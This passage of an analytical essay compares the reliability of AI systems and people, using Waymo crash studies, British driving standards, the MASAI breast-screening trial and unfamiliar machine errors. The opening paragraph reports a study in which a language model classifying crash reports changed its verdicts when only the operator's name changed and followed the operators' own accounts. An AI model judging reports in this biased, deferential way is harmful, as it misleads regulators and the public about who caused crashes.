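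Marking is hard to keep blind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the crash reports that operators of automated cars must file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Changing only the operator's name altered the model's classification of whether a crash was serious enough for the police in 14 percent of test cases. The model's classifications also followed the operators' version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had run into something, but the model classified only 7 that way. Human markers may be less easily swayed, but they too can usually tell from the wording that a company is describing its own car.

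When the number of demands is missing, Pan and colleagues use failure reports only to sort the failures by cause. Most operators of automated cars report their crashes but not their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can say how often their cars crash.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is its latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers and covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

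The researchers, who work for Waymo, had to deal with the fact that robotaxis and private cars drive at different times. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crash two to six times as often per mile as they do on average. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), only 1.5 percent of human mileage falls in those hours, and Waymo's cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight. The researchers therefore calculated how often people would crash if they drove where and when Waymo does:

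benchmark = sum of (share of Waymo's miles in a place and period) × (human crash rate there)

Suppose people crash once per million miles by day and five times per million by night. If they do 2 percent of their driving at night, they average 1.08 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 20 percent of its driving at night should be compared with a human rate of 1.8. In the real data, the adjustment raised the human crash rate by 41 to 71 percent.

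| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate against the benchmark | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag going off | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Without the adjustment, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be between 69 and 75 percent, which is still large. Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 80 instead of 440. Slightly more than half of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

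These results easily satisfy the first meaning of "match". They also satisfy the second for injuries, since the reduction is at least as large for the worse crashes. The evidence on groups is nearly as good. Waymo's rates of injury and airbag crashes were significantly lower in every period of the day and week that Scanlon and colleagues examined. For serious or fatal injuries, the difference was significant only between midnight and 4 a.m. and on weekday evenings after 8 p.m., presumably because the other periods had too few such crashes to detect a difference.

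Waymo has since more than doubled its mileage, to over 270 million miles by June 2026. Its own figures for those miles show the same 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. They also show 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, which Waymo says is 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. This implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58.

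### Why deaths are still an open question

Waymo acknowledges that fatal crashes are too rare for a direct comparison with human drivers, and an independent study supports this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found no fatal crashes in roughly the first 50 million miles Waymo drove without a driver. Human drivers in the same cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on similar roads. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none.

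At the same human rate, a fleet would be expected to have about six fatal crashes in 270 million miles. It would still have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time, so even half the human number would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. The comparison also depends on where the human drivers are. Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, and that a national average would be wrong by a factor of three for both cities.

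The 90 percent fall in serious and fatal injuries combined doesn't settle the matter, because that figure consists mostly of injuries that people survived.

### What independent researchers found

Teoh and colleagues compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 and concluded that Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. They didn't adjust for the time of day, and their study is a preprint submitted to a journal.

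The researchers spent most of their effort defining failure. Until 2025, NHTSA made companies report any physical contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read every report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, 64 met that test, including doubtful cases. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Counting all 372 would have given a rate of 7.4 per million, 83 percent higher than the human rate.

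So a lot depends on judgments about written reports, which the companies themselves supply. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at police involvement across all companies. The police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes the researchers considered too minor to report, 42 percent of the possibly reportable ones, and 68 percent of the definitely reportable ones. The researchers take this as a sign that their method, if anything, overcounts automated cars' crashes. But their percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted, which suggests a slight undercount. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its crash rate 64 percent below the human one.

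The results by type of crash are more informative than the total:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
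| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Waymo's advantage is largest where the car's own driving matters most. Being hit from behind depends more on other drivers, and the reduction in those crashes is smaller and might be due to chance. The study includes only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether the cars are safer than people around them. The true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to more than triple it. A larger Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Jang, it found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

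The results also differ by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on only two crashes. The smaller difference in San Francisco is probably due to incomplete data on human crashes. Human drivers there have unusually few police-reported crashes, but more than half of those involve an injury, compared with under a third in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco go unreported. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate is 76 percent lower in San Francisco, 77 percent lower in Los Angeles and 81 percent lower in Phoenix.

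Injury counts are also biased in favor of automated cars, because an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had no passengers. Jang found that among crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a tow, 28 percent of those involving automated cars injured somebody, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. Among occupied automated cars, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap. The effect on Waymo's injury rate is smaller. In 21 of its 64 crashes, someone was hurt or it was unclear whether anyone was. If the empty cars had produced such crashes as often as the occupied ones did, there would have been about 29, and the rate would have been 66 percent below the human rate instead of 75 percent.

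Other criticisms concern what the studies leave out. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash counts omit cars that pass school buses, park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. It adds that robotaxis spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, which adds traffic. The extra traffic alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit. With an injury crash rate 82 percent lower per mile, Waymo would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the people it replaced before total injury crashes rose. The school bus complaint is stronger, because a car that passes a stopped bus has failed at its task even if no child was crossing, and none of these studies would record the failure.

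None of this evidence applies to other companies. Jang covered them all by comparing the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers', and single-vehicle crashes made up about a fifth to a half as large a share. But this comparison doesn't measure how often cars crash, so a company's cars could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo's and ten times as many.

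### The careful and competent driver

All these studies compare Waymo with the drivers actually on the road, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues say that outperforming these drivers overall doesn't make a car "safe", and that comparing the cars with a good driver is equally legitimate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. A vehicle can meet one aim without meeting the other. A mediocre automated car that mostly replaced drunk drivers would make the roads safer but still be less safe than a careful driver. An excellent one could be as safe as a careful driver but fail to make the roads safer if cheap rides drew enough people out of trains and onto the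 road.

The first aim is hard to test because crash records don't identify careful and competent drivers, but we can estimate how good such drivers would have to be to beat the machine. On the IIHS figures, Waymo crashes 0.32 times as often as the average driver, so careful drivers would have to crash less than about a third as often as average to beat it. If they crash half as often as average, Waymo's advantage shrinks from 68 to 36 percent, or to 20 percent at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval.

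The choice of human driver for comparison matters most at night. Matching by time of day adjusts Waymo's benchmark for the greater danger of driving at hours like 2 a.m., which is partly due to more drivers being drunk or tired. A careful driver at that hour still has to cope with the dark and with everyone else's driving, but isn't drunk. The adjusted benchmark is therefore suitable for estimating how many crashes robotaxis prevent, but it overstates how well they drive.

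Insurance claims provide a partial test against a stricter benchmark. Waymo reports that its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. These figures imply that people in the newest cars have 14 to 20 percent fewer claims than average. However, this stricter benchmark excludes only older cars and still includes careless drivers of new ones.

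The British phrase also covers more than crashes. Its wording resembles the definition of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A regulator who read the phrase that way would count every time a vehicle illegally passed a school bus.

### Breast screening with and without AI

Medical studies can assign treatments at random, which crash studies can't do. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every image. In the other, an AI system first gave each image a risk score. Most images then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two, who could also see the areas the system had marked as suspicious. The AI method required 44 percent fewer readings.

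The best measure of failure in screening is the interval cancer, which is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening is due. Some interval cancers grew too fast for anyone to have seen them earlier, but others are ones that the readers missed. Gommers and colleagues published the trial's interval cancer results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
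|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so the result just passed as non-inferior. It doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1. The same data would have failed with a 15 percent margin, which is why the researchers had to set the margin beforehand.

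The higher sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. The two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the first and 355 in the second. Many of the extra 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others may be growths that would never have caused trouble. Finding a harmless growth raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one, but it leads to unnecessary treatment. Counting interval cancers avoids this problem because nearly all of them are found through symptoms rather than screening.

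The trial also reported failures by kind. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI support and 89 without it, and 38 large ones compared with 48. Both differences favor AI support but are small enough to be due to chance.

MASAI tested radiologists and an AI system working together. A radiologist looked at every image and decided whether to call the woman back. The AI system determined only how many radiologists looked at each image and which areas were marked for them. The result therefore supports using the system in place of a second radiologist for most women, in a program with similar equipment and experienced radiologists. It doesn't show how many cancers the system would have missed on its own, or whether radiologists will be as alert after ten years of trusting its scores. The same caution applies less strongly to Waymo, whose cars can request help from remote staff.

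A trial of this design also cannot test the fifth meaning of "match". Each woman had her mammogram read in only one way, so nobody knows which of the 82 interval cancers two radiologists would have caught. To find out, researchers would have to have the same images read both ways and then follow the women to see who was diagnosed with cancer.

### Errors that no person would make

Even if a system made fewer errors than people in a fair comparison, some would still object if its remaining errors were ones that no person would make. A radiologist might understandably overlook a faint shadow, but a system that overlooks a large, obvious tumor seems unable to recognize tumors at all, and people may reasonably wonder what other basic errors it will make. They also find it hard to predict when such a system will fail, so they can't watch for its errors.

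The usual reply is that a missed tumor is just as dangerous whether or not the mistake makes sense. People also make errors that no machine would, such as falling asleep at the wheel, and these are easier to forgive because they are familiar, but no less deadly. One reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* complained that people judge AI systems by the errors a human would have avoided and give them no credit for avoiding errors a human would have made. In the X-ray example, that would mean counting the 700 errors that only the system made and ignoring the 700 that only the radiologists made.

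Unlike errors can even be an advantage when people and machines work together. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person, the AI system and their final joint decision were right. Suppose a radiologist keeps to any reading on which both agree and decides the rest. In the X-ray example, both were wrong on 300 images, and each was wrong alone on 700. If the radiologist corrects x of the system's 700 errors, and wrongly overrules it on y of the 700 images that only the system had read correctly, then

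team errors = 300 + (700 − x) + y

The team makes fewer errors than the system's 1,000 whenever good corrections outnumber bad ones. With 500 good corrections and 300 bad ones, it makes 800 errors. If the system had made the same 1,000 errors as the radiologists, working together could not have helped.

In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that such gains could persist despite automation bias as long as the users' and the system's errors differed enough. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which a system is so much more accurate than its users that they stop correcting it, even when it makes unfamiliar errors that a person could have spotted.

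Replacing people with a system that makes fewer errors can still leave more errors uncaught, because existing safeguards were developed for human mistakes and may miss other kinds. Suppose people make 100 errors in 10,000 tasks and the usual checks catch 95 percent of them, so 5 get through. A new system makes only 40 errors in the same number of tasks, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and the checks catch 60 percent, so 16 get through. The checks would have to catch more than 87.5 percent of the system's errors for fewer to get through than before.

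A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how a driverless car can lack a safeguard that human drivers provide. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have stopped and got out to look after hitting somebody, so nobody had needed a separate device to ensure this. Similarly, a firefighter can shout at a driver who is blocking an emergency vehicle to move, but this doesn't work when the car has no driver.

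On the road, other drivers are the most important safeguard, and they might be bad at predicting an automated car. The evidence on this is fairly reassuring. If Waymo's cars braked unexpectedly, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end one another. In the IIHS data, they did so about 40 percent less often, though the uncertainty range includes no difference. Jang's results are more ambiguous. When an automated car and another vehicle going the same way sideswiped each other, the automated car was standing still 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven cars in the same position. The automated cars may stop where nobody expects them to, or they may so rarely sideswipe anything while moving that only the other drivers' mistakes are left.

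Unfamiliar errors can also do harm through the public's reaction to them. Teoh and colleagues say that two crashes, the one in San Francisco and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to shut down both companies' programs. If a system is safer than people on average, withdrawing it after a bizarre failure may lead to more deaths than the failure itself caused. Its developer therefore has a reason to remove strange errors first, even where ordinary ones do slightly more harm.

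A company can learn whether its safeguards work on the new errors before an accident happens. It can take errors that the system made in testing and plant them in the work, as it would to test a clerk.
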